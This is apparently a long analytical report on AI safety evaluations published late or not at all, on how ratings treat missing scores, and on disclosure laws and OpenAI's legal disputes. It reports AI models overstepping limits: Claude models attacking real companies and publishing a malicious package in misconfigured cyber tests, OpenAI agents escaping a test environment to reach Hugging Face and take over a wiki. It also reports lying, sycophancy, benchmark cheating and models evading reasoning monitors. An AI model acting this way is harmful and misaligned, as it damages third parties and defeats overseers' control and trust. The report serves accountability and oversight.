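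The gap was small on well-known tests. V4 scored 90% on GPQA Diamond and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, which tests translating software between programming languages, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. DeepSeek could not have withheld its PortBench score, because CAISI had built the test and kept it private. Published scores can therefore make a model look better than it is even when the developer hides nothing, perhaps because developers prepare their models for widely used tests.

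### Anthropic's late assessments of its own models

#### The sabotage report on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card that included tests for misaligned behaviour. The card did not include a full assessment of whether the model might sabotage its users' or Anthropic's work in ways that could contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published a full assessment, as a pilot, in October 2025.

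The report is a structured argument rather than a single test. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 did not have consistent dangerous goals, was not good enough at sabotage to carry out a complex plan without being caught, and had limited opportunities to try. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". METR reviewed the report and agreed that the risk was very low, but disagreed with parts of the argument and evidence.

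This is one of the most reassuring late assessments, and an outside organisation checked it. But it does not compare the model with other developers' models. Its conclusion also depends on the model's abilities and on how people used it at the time, so an assessor would have to repeat the work before applying the conclusion to a more capable successor.

#### The search through old test runs

In July 2026, Anthropic found that its models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests. It checked because OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began searching its stored test transcripts on 23 July for signs that Claude had reached the internet when it should not have been able to.

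Anthropic found suspicious transcripts on the first day of its search and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs. It told or tried to tell the three organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. The two it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions, so the incidents might have stayed unknown without the search.

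In each test, Anthropic had asked Claude to break into a fictional computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It told Claude that it had no internet access, but the test environment, built by the outside company Irregular, was connected by mistake. The models reacted differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target in four separate runs. It recognised that the company was real and carried on.
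- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, where 15 real systems installed it in about an hour.
- An internal research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In a follow-up that September, Anthropic explained that its first search was incomplete. It had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and the agent had missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while preparing material for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so the July statement that the earliest incidents dated from April was wrong.

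Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million (about 2%), which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is substantial evidence that the problem was not widespread, although it relies on Anthropic's own records and on Claude's ability to recognise misconduct by other Claude models.

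An assessor should calculate the failure rate using only the runs in which a model had an attack task, a working internet connection and no way to finish inside the test environment. That rate could be high even with only four incidents in 481 million transcripts, because most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to attack a real system.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude appeared to believe that everything it attacked was part of a simulation. To check this, Anthropic restarted the models partway through the transcripts, sometimes after altering the evidence they saw. Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model usually continued the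 attack when Anthropic reran it, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a problem with the supply of evaluations, because the same outside partner had built all four. The misconfiguration explains how the models got onto the internet, but the reruns show that it does not fully explain what they did there. Better isolation would therefore prevent the harm without correcting the models' propensity to act this way.

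Anthropic acknowledged that it had no warning from its pre-release tests of misalignment this severe. It had never given a model a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the exercise's limits. When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic added such tests to its pre-release checks and signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

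#### A smaller search by CAISI

Searching old transcripts can also show that a suspected problem was absent or minor. CAISI searched its records of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, for cases in which a model had found the answer online instead of solving the problem. It found three cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for nine other models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1. Cheating of this kind had therefore not inflated the scores much, even though the models had internet access.

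### Who gets tested late

The table brings the cases together and gives the reason for each late test, as far as the record shows it.

| System | Missing at release | Later tester | Main finding | Reason for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 update | Sycophancy | OpenAI | Too sycophantic to keep; withdrawn within days | Visible misbehaviour |
| GPT-4.1 | System card | SplxAI, Anthropic | More open to misuse than GPT-4o in one test; both did poorly in the other | Commercial red-teaming; agreed exchange of tests |
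| Grok 4 | System card | xAI, Microsoft | Few harmful answers in xAI's tests; less aligned than peers in Microsoft's | Late documentation; checks on models Microsoft offers |
| DeepSeek R1 and R1-0528 | Resistance to misuse | Cisco, CAISI | Close to some 2024 peers; far worse than 2025 American ones | Sudden popularity; government mandate |
| GLM-5.2 | Agent security, safeguards, cyber capability | CAISI | Resisted public hijacking attacks; weaker biology safeguards than American models | Government mandate |
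| Kimi K2 Thinking | Independent cyber and censorship results | CAISI | Weaker at cyber tasks than American models; censored mainly in Chinese | Government mandate |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Scores outside the developer's chosen tests | CAISI | About six months further behind than its own scores suggested | Government mandate |
| Claude Opus 4 | Full sabotage assessment | Anthropic, METR | Very low risk | Pilot of a new kind of report |
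| Four Claude models | Conduct in a misconfigured cyber test | Anthropic | Four incidents | A similar incident at OpenAI |

These cases cannot be used to estimate the failure rate of untested systems, because they are not a random sample. Suppose 20 of 100 untested systems would fail a test. If testers examine half of the failing systems but only a tenth of the others, because the failing ones have attracted complaints, ten of the 18 systems they test will fail. That is 56%, compared with a true rate of 20%. If journalists then report every failure but only half of the passes, readers will see ten failures in 14 cases, or 71%.

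Government mandates reduce this problem but introduce another. CAISI chooses prominent Chinese models, most of them downloadable, and compares them with leading American models from much richer companies. A difference between the two groups could come from money, national priorities, the absence of outside filters or a lack of testing before release. CAISI's results can help someone choose between two models it tested, but they cannot show which of these causes is responsible for a difference.

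The systems with published results are not a reliable standard of good behaviour either. GPT-4o and Grok Code Fast 1 both had cards, but GPT-4o did about as badly as GPT-4.1 in Anthropic's misuse tests, and Grok Code Fast 1 lied more often than Grok 4. The Claude models had some of the longest cards in the industry, and Anthropic still missed the behaviour behind the four incidents. Publication did help in a more limited way, because a buyer who read that Grok Code Fast 1 lied in 71.9% of cases could decide not to use it for anything that depended on honesty.

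### What a fair comparison would need

To find out whether systems without a published result really are worse, a researcher would have to test both groups in the same way:

1. List every model released in a given period, before looking at any results.
2. Use archived cards to record which models had a published result for the property on release day.
3. Test all of them, or a random sample from each group, with the same questions and settings.
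4. Compare the failure rates among models that are alike in ways a buyer can already see, such as capability, release date, developer and whether anyone can download them.

The last step matters because a buyer already knows these things. If downloadable models fail more often and lack results more often, a missing result may add no information once the buyer knows a model is downloadable.

The study would need about 82 models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 20% and 40% at the usual 5% significance level. Only nine of the Chinese releases that SemiAnalysis counted had a matching safety result by launch, which is too few. Of the 186 release reports that Reuel and colleagues collected, 61 at least mentioned bias and 125 did not mention it. Groups of those sizes would give almost the same chance of detecting the difference, but some of the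 models are no longer available, and a mention of bias is not always a test result.

None of the tests described above makes this comparison. CAISI met one of the requirements by choosing its benchmarks before testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it tested one model's reported and unreported abilities, not a sample of models with and without published results. Anthropic's exchange with OpenAI put GPT-4.1, which had no system card, through the same tests as models with cards, but one model cannot represent all those without cards. HELM's common tests suggest that such a study is feasible, but someone would still have to sort the models by what was missing at release and compare the two groups.

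## Entering a missing result in a rating or ranking

Ratings and rankings combine many results into one grade or place. Their compilers can seldom test every system themselves, so they need a rule for missing results. Any rule that produces a single order, even one that leaves them out, amounts to a guess about what those results would have been, and that guess can decide which system ranks first.

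### Six treatments of one blank

Suppose three safety tests score AI systems from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer systems. System A scores 80 on each of the first two tests and has no result on the third. System B scores 75, 75 and 70, averaging 73.3, and System C scores 90, 60 and 40, averaging 63.3.

| Treatment of A's blank | Value entered | A's average | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | None | 80 | A, B, C |
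| Count it as zero | 0 | 53.3 | B, C, A |
| Enter the others' mean | 55 | 71.7 | B, A, C |
| Enter a prediction from A's other scores | 60 | 73.3 | A and B tie, then C |
| Use only the two tests that all three took | None | 80 | A, then B and C tie |
| Give a range | 0 to 100 | 53.3 to 86.7 | A could be first, second or last |

Leaving the blank out gives A the same average as entering 80, which amounts to assuming that A would do as well on the third test as on the other two. That is generous, because the third test seems harder. B and C averaged 75 on the first two tests and 55 on the third. Leaving the blank out would help A even if its result were missing by accident.

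Counting the blank as zero follows the unraveling argument in assuming the worst. Zero may be too low even for a very bad system. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing scores about 25, and entering 25 would give A an average of 61.7, which still puts it last. The compiler also needs to check which end of the scale is bad. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, zero is the most reassuring score, so entering it for a missing result would reward the developer for not reporting one.

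Entering the mean of the other systems' results assumes that A is typical and that its result is missing for a reason unrelated to quality. Predicting the result from A's other scores avoids the first assumption. A scored five points more than the average of B and C on the first two tests, so adding five to their average of 55 on the missing test gives 60. BenchPress applies the same idea to a much larger table. The prediction still assumes that the developer did not leave the result out because it was bad.

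Comparing systems only on the tests they all took avoids filling in the missing result, but it discards good data. B scored 30 points more than C on the third test, and without that test the two tie. One system with few results can therefore weaken the comparison among all the others.

Entering the missing score as a range from 0 to 100 requires no assumption about its value and shows how much the order depends on it. A comes first if the missing score is above 60, second if it is between 30 and 60, and last if it is below 30. An assessor who has good reason to put the score between 35 and 80 can rank A above C but cannot tell whether A ranks above B.

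Statisticians have a similar problem when a method crashes on some runs of a comparison. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, describe a team that filled the gaps with the average of the completed runs if a method failed on less than a fifth of its runs on a dataset, and otherwise entered the score of random guessing. Nießl and colleagues suggest a formula that moves gradually from the average towards guessing as more runs fail, so that one extra failure does not change the result abruptly. They also report that many studies do not state their rule, and that they knew of no guidance on choosing one. Whoever compiles a ranking should fix and publish the rule before seeing the scores, because the choice of rule can determine which system ranks first.

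### Combining incomplete rankings

Averages have another weakness, which is that tests with unusually high or widely spread scores can dominate them. Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, therefore use only the order of the systems on each test. Their method has four steps:

1. On each test, put the systems that have a score in order.
2. Consider every complete ranking that keeps this order, with the untested systems in any position.
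3. For each pair of systems, find the share of these rankings in which one is above the other, and give it that share of a point.
4. Add up each system's points over all the tests, and rank the systems by their totals. This is the Borda count, a method that also serves to count votes in elections.

On the third test in the example, B beat C and A has no score. Three complete rankings fit this result: A-B-C, B-A-C and B-C-A. A is above B in one of the three and above C in two, so it gets 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 point.

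| System | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1⅔ | 2⅔ |
| C | 2 | 0 | ⅓ | 2⅓ |

A comes first. Ten systems can have millions of complete rankings, so Himmi and colleagues derived a formula that gives the shares without listing every ranking.

The method always gives an untested system the points for a place in the middle, which favours weak systems and penalises strong ones. If A had taken the third test and scored below 40, all three systems would have tied on three points, so A's developer gains by leaving out a bad result under this method too.

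To test the method, Himmi and colleagues took four collections of language benchmarks, removed some of the scores at random and compared the new ranking with the one from the full data. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Their rankings changed less than rankings based on averages of the remaining scores, often by more than 0.1 in tau, especially with 5% to 40% of the scores missing. On GLUE, a collection of nine tasks with 105 systems, the two methods picked the same winner only 10% of the time.

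One run with ten systems and 18 of 40 scores missing shows why averages did badly. System M7's only score was 92.6, on a task where all six tested systems scored 89 or more. It ranked third on that task, but the average ranked it first overall. The Borda count ranked M7 fifth, but also ranked M5, which had no scores, ahead of three systems that had some.

Himmi and colleagues compared each method with its own ranking from the full data, so these experiments measure stability. A method could be stable and still put the wrong system first. The researchers also removed scores only at random, so the results do not show how a method performs when developers withhold bad scores.

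Himmi and colleagues also give a margin of error for each pair of systems, which shrinks as the number of tests grows. By their formula, a difference can be significant at the 10% level only if there are at least five tests, and with exactly five, one system must win them all. Three tests are therefore too few to show a significant difference between A and B, even with no missing results.

Later methods use incomplete results in other ways. *ONEBench to Test Them All* (2024) applies the Plackett–Luce model, which estimates each system's strength from only the comparisons that took place, so a missing result does not move a strong system towards the middle of the ranking. The researchers report that the model works even with very incomplete data. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) compares two methods of combining rankings, which give the same result when every ranking is complete. If a ranking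 has a gap, Kendall–tau aggregation discards the whole ranking, while Kemeny–Young uses the part that exists.

*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulates three patterns of missing answers, including one in which the answers are not missing at random. Under complex patterns, mirt, an established statistical package, consistently failed to produce any estimate. Users can at least see that kind of failure, whereas an average over the remaining scores always produces a number, with no sign of a problem.

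### What published ratings do

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, most of which concern whether the company has disclosed something, and gives no credit for a missing result. One indicator requires a developer to test a model's risks before release and publish the results at the same time as the model, so a developer that publishes them months later should not get the point. Good and bad results receive the same credit. Because the index explicitly measures transparency, a low score for undisclosed results is accurate, but readers should not treat it as a safety score.

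SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' safety policies, works similarly. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 policies on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%. That score fairly describes the documents, but Stelling and colleagues warn that documented commitments may not match what companies do.

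A blank also usually lowers the grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), although the index has no fixed rule for missing evidence. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area and then averaged the areas. In the evidence sheets for the previous edition, the institute entered "Not Mentioned" for five of eight companies on tests of autonomous AI research, and the experts had to decide how to interpret that.

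In the 2026 edition, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F for risk assessment, where the experts had little or nothing to assess. On governance, some experts found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three still got an F. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice.

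Leaving out a category can have a modest effect on the overall grade. Alibaba Cloud scored 0.87 out of a possible 4.3, a D−. Without risk assessment, its score would rise to 1.04 at most, a D.

Rankings of models more often ignore blanks. *SlopBench* (2026) ranks 18 models by how repetitive their writing is, and averages the available outputs without penalizing missing ones. Only 1.15% of the outputs were missing, but they were concentrated in a few models, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, which lacked 77 of its 270 workplace-chat outputs. When the researchers ranked the models again using only the scenarios that all 18 had completed, seven models in the middle of the ranking changed places, though each stayed within its published margin of error. Anyone compiling a ranking that ignores blanks can run the same check if enough shared tests remain.

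The compiler of a rating or ranking can also exclude any system with a missing result. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, did this for an analysis of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Of its 4,576 models, 181 had incomplete results. Kearns found that the gaps were unrelated to the models' size, publication date or overall performance, and dropped those models. This loses little data when 4% of models have gaps, but it would remove most of the sparse table behind BenchPress. The gaps in that table also follow a pattern. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that popular models and benchmarks have a disproportionate share of the scores.

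### Whether silence should count as failure

If a compiler ignores blanks, developers gain by withholding bad scores. In the example, C could raise its average from 63.3 to 90 and move from last place to first by withholding its 60 and its 40. If blanks counted as zero, withholding those scores would cut its average to 30.

Developers have already benefited from a rule of this kind. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred, and that Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. The researchers' simulation suggests that testing ten versions raises the best score by about 100 points. They also entered identical models more than once and got different scores, so a company could gain from luck alone.

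Penalising non-disclosure can also lead companies to disclose more. In 2024, the transparency index team started asking companies for reports, and each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The average score rose from 37 to 58. It then fell to about 41 in 2025, but that edition covered different companies and used new indicators, which Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says set a higher bar. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies try to avoid very low scores but have little incentive to aim for high ones. If so, a penalty may get developers to publish only basic information.

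The objection to scoring a missing result as zero is that it turns a safety rating into a rating of openness. xAI published a high lying rate for Grok Code Fast 1, equivalent to an honesty score of 28 out of 100. Under this rule, that model would rank above a much more honest one whose developer had published nothing. The rule also favours companies with staff to write reports, and it penalises older systems for lacking tests that did not exist when they were released.

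The AI Safety Index shows how far disclosure and measured safety can diverge. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each got an F for risk assessment but a C− for current harms, an area that draws on outside benchmarks and reported incidents. Meta got a higher grade than both for risk assessment (D+) and a lower one for current harms (D−). DeepSeek and Mistral did badly in both areas. Experts assigned all these grades, so they are not pure measurements, but a reader who used the risk assessment grades to predict the current harms grades would have wrongly ranked Meta above Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai.

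A rating can meet both concerns by reporting safety and disclosure separately. The AI agent index described by the University of Cambridge does something similar, separately counting the 198 of 1,350 fields for which the researchers found no public information. A compiler who needs a single ranking can enter the low end of a well-supported range for the missing result. If that range is 35 to 80, A gets 35 on the third test and an average of 65, which puts it second. Its developer can then improve A's place by publishing a good result, and the compiler hasn't claimed that A would score zero. A developer with a result below 35 still gains by withholding it, but much less than if the compiler ignored the blank.

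### A model entry

An assessor who enters an estimate should record enough for someone else to check or replace it. This is an entry for the missing score in the example, with invented dates:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and property | System A, version released 2 March 2026; score on safety test 3 |
| Kind of gap | The test existed at release. The system card does not mention it, and it is unknown whether the developer ran it. |
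| Best estimate | 60 out of 100 (not measured) |
| Basis | B and C average 55 on this test. A scored five points more than their average on the other two tests. No deduction for selective publication. |
| Range | 35 to 80, by the assessor's judgement, since two comparison systems are too few to calculate an interval; 0 to 100 with no assumptions |
| Date | 1 June 2026, using results published by that day |
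| What would change it | A test of the March version would replace the estimate. Evidence that the developer ran the test and withheld the result would lower it. Results from more comparable systems could move it either way. A new version of A would need its own entry. |

The words "not measured" should stay next to the number wherever it appears. If someone copies only the 60 into another table, the estimate will look like a test result, and any prediction method trained on that table would use it as if it had been measured.

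## What developers must disclose, and what the law infers from silence

Whoever compiles a ranking can choose how to treat a missing result, but courts and regulators must follow legal rules. Much depends on whether those rules required the developer to run the test, keep the result or publish it. If they didn't, the developer can lawfully stay silent, even about a bad result. Breaching any of these duties may lead to a demand for documents, a fine or a presumption against the developer in court.

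Most of these laws cover only new or changed systems, so an assessor of an older system should start with the dates.

| Law | Applies from | Systems already released | Consequence of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Models marketed before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 | Information request, evaluation by the Commission, fine |
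| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | No model report unless the developer substantially modifies the model | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| California's training-data law | 1 January 2026 | Covered back to January 2022 | No penalty of its own |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Mainly new and substantially modified models | Civil penalty |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 | The 1985 directive still governs them | Presumption of defect, if the defendant withholds evidence in court |

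### The European AI Act

The AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, including its tests of the model and their results. The developer must also give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of a model that poses such risks must also evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, and report serious incidents.

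Of these documents, only the training-data summary has to be public. Developers must give the test results to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request. A developer can therefore comply without publishing any safety scores, so their absence is not evidence of a breach. The Act also exempts models under a free and open licence from the documentation requirement, unless they pose systemic risks.

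Because of the cut-off date, models released within weeks of each other can have different compliance deadlines. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, so if it offered the model in the EU then, it has until 2 August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the cut-off and had to comply from the start.

Developers of older models may no longer have all the information. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines do not require them to retrain a model or make it unlearn something if this cannot be done for past actions, if some information on the training data is unavailable, or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. The Commission's template for the training-data summary makes a similar allowance. In both cases, the developer must state what is missing and justify the omission. Readers then at least know about the gap and can examine the developer's reason for it, which system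 cards seldom allow.

These concessions apply to training data. A developer that has a model's weights can still test it, so a lost training record does not explain a missing safety result.

Developers must also keep their documents current. If a developer trains a model on additional data, the template calls for an updated summary every six months, or sooner if the change is material. Companies that follow the transparency chapter of the EU's code of practice keep earlier versions of a model's documentation for ten years after the model's release. A regulator could use those versions to see which results the developer had on release day, even after the public card has changed.

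OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how one company applies the code to the safety report it sends to the AI Office. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. An unchanged report may therefore mean that OpenAI considered an update and decided it was unnecessary.

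The European Commission lists neither Meta nor any of the large Chinese developers among the code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Not signing isn't a breach, but the Commission warns in its guidelines that developers outside the code should expect more requests for information and access, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

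Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can first demand documents and information from a developer. If the answers are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access through its API or, if necessary, the source code. It can then request changes to the model, restrict it or recall it. A developer that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

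The Act never tells the Commission to assume that an undocumented model is dangerous. If a developer does not answer a request for information, the Commission can fine it for not answering and test the model to learn about the risk. The Act does not require the Commission to announce these requests, so it could have made some even if none are public.

The EU's 2026 omnibus law postpones duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, but not for general-purpose models. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. A system already on the market by its date generally comes under those duties only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. A private employer could therefore use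 a hiring tool from 2026 for years without its supplier having to produce the accuracy tests that the AI Act requires for a new one.

### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to publish more than the AI Act does. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Fortune (2026) reports that covered developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and mitigate catastrophic risks.

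SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. According to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly, the model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also do so in one of a few specified ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Flattery, bias and ordinary inaccuracy fall outside the definition, so a developer can leave them untested without breaking this law.

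When a large developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. The developer may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The public can therefore expect the report to include either the results of these assessments or a notice that material was removed.

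SB 53 requires each company to write its own framework and follow it, but does not prescribe particular tests, so the required tests may differ between companies. A reader has to compare a company's system card with its framework to find out whether a missing result breaches the law.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a company made reasonably and in good faith. A company that falsely claims to have tested for dangerous capabilities now risks a penalty, so an unsupported claim that testing took place carries slightly more weight than it did before. The law was not yet in force when xAI's adviser denied in July 2025 that the company had skipped such tests.

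Developers must also report some incidents to the state. Fortune gives the usual deadline as 15 days after unauthorised access or loss of control leads to injury or damage, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Companies do not have to disclose less serious events. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026. OpenAI knew about the takeover but did not disclose it, and later said it was not a security incident.

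In September OpenAI started a voluntary scheme for reporting model misbehaviour, with six initial cases. It cautioned that these were not a complete account and did not show how often its models misbehave. An assessor can use the cases to decide what kinds of misconduct to test for, but not to estimate a failure rate.

OpenAI has also asked California for a stricter law that would explicitly require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente*. SB 53 already requires large developers to assess whether a model could evade oversight during internal use. They send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so the public may never see them.

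New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows California's law closely but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

California's training data law, AB 2013, is unusual because it also covers older systems. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), developers must post a summary of the training data, covering 12 categories of information, for any generative AI system made available since January 2022. A buyer can therefore look for a summary for a system released four years before the law took effect.

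AB 2013 is weak on enforcement. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the law does not specify how detailed the summary must be and has no enforcement provision of its own, so the state would probably have to rely on its general unfair competition law. xAI sued in December 2025 to overturn AB 2013, arguing among other things that it forces companies to give up trade secrets. The Open Markets Institute has since joined an appeal brief defending a California training-data disclosure law, on the grounds that governments have long required factual disclosures about commercial products.

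State duties could also disappear. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that would displace state AI laws, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that Congress might remove the state laws before a federal replacement could work. The institute also noted that several risks in the proposal, including loss of control, have no agreed evaluation method.

### The dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers

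The first accusation that OpenAI had broken SB 53 came in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for a model with High cyber capability. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also operate independently over long periods, and it believed this model could not. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

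In May OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, and designated it as its SB 53 framework. It covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The EU's code of practice lists the same four, and OpenAI also uses the document to meet its duties under that code.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had said it would give each new model a tier from one to three in every category. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contain no tiers. The Midas Project counts at least three violations. It stresses loss of control because OpenAI disclosed in July that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder,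 argues that SB 53 lets companies choose their own rules but requires them to follow those rules.

OpenAI told the reporters it was "confident" that it complied. It said that the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices match particular legal requirements.

OpenAI's commitment was narrower than this account suggests. The framework defines tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. The framework thus includes manipulation again, after OpenAI stopped treating it as a critical risk the year before (Goldman and Kahn, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025), but it has no scale for rating a model on that risk.

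For the other categories, OpenAI says it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It also calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those for the risk that a model improves itself. It never explicitly says that it will publish a tier for each model.

Readers can infer some of the missing information from OpenAI's High and Critical ratings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three GPT-5.6 models High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk. The newer framework's descriptions of tier 2 closely match those High ratings, and its tier 3 for cyberattacks matches Critical, the rating OpenAI gave Astra. GPT-5.6 would therefore probably be in tier 2 for both risks, and Astra in tier 3 for cyberattacks.

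No such translation works for loss of control. OpenAI stated that GPT-5.6 was below High for self-improvement, but that covers only one part of the category. Under the framework, a tier 2 model does complex, sustained tasks about as well as an expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI reported in the Astra card that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic workplace tests, but a model can improve in this way and still be able to hide from a monitor. OpenAI also concluded that it needed ways to audit a model's alignment beyond reading its reasoning, which makes the missing tier harder to guess.

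The claim that OpenAI had to publish a tier number is weaker than the claim that it had to summarise an assessment of loss of control, because SB 53 requires a summary of the assessments a company makes under its framework but does not mention tiers. In its framework, OpenAI says it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting the remaining risk, and documents the results in a report that it equates with California's transparency report. OpenAI's best defence is that the alignment findings in its system cards amount to the required summary. A court would have to compare the cards with the framework to decide.

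The cards alone do not show whether OpenAI carried out the full assessment. It may have broken its own framework if it did not, or the publication duty if it did but left the result out. OpenAI's later post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), says that models must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from there to public release. The post shows that OpenAI had a process for assessing alignment by November, but it is weak evidence of what the company did for GPT-5.6 because OpenAI had tightened its requirements since July.

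#### California's investigation and lawsuit

California served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, but its formal investigation concerned a different matter, the Hugging Face incident. The California Department of Justice announced the subpoena the next day in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The department also continued to monitor the whole industry's compliance with California law.

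California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions and failed to follow its own internal policies. The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major laboratory had identified.

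The suit could establish what OpenAI knew about loss of control, but the court can rule on nuisance or unfair competition without deciding whether the system cards met SB 53. An assessor should treat the tier dispute as an unresolved allegation.

California also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. In its complaint, the state says the true extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's lack of transparency, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to.

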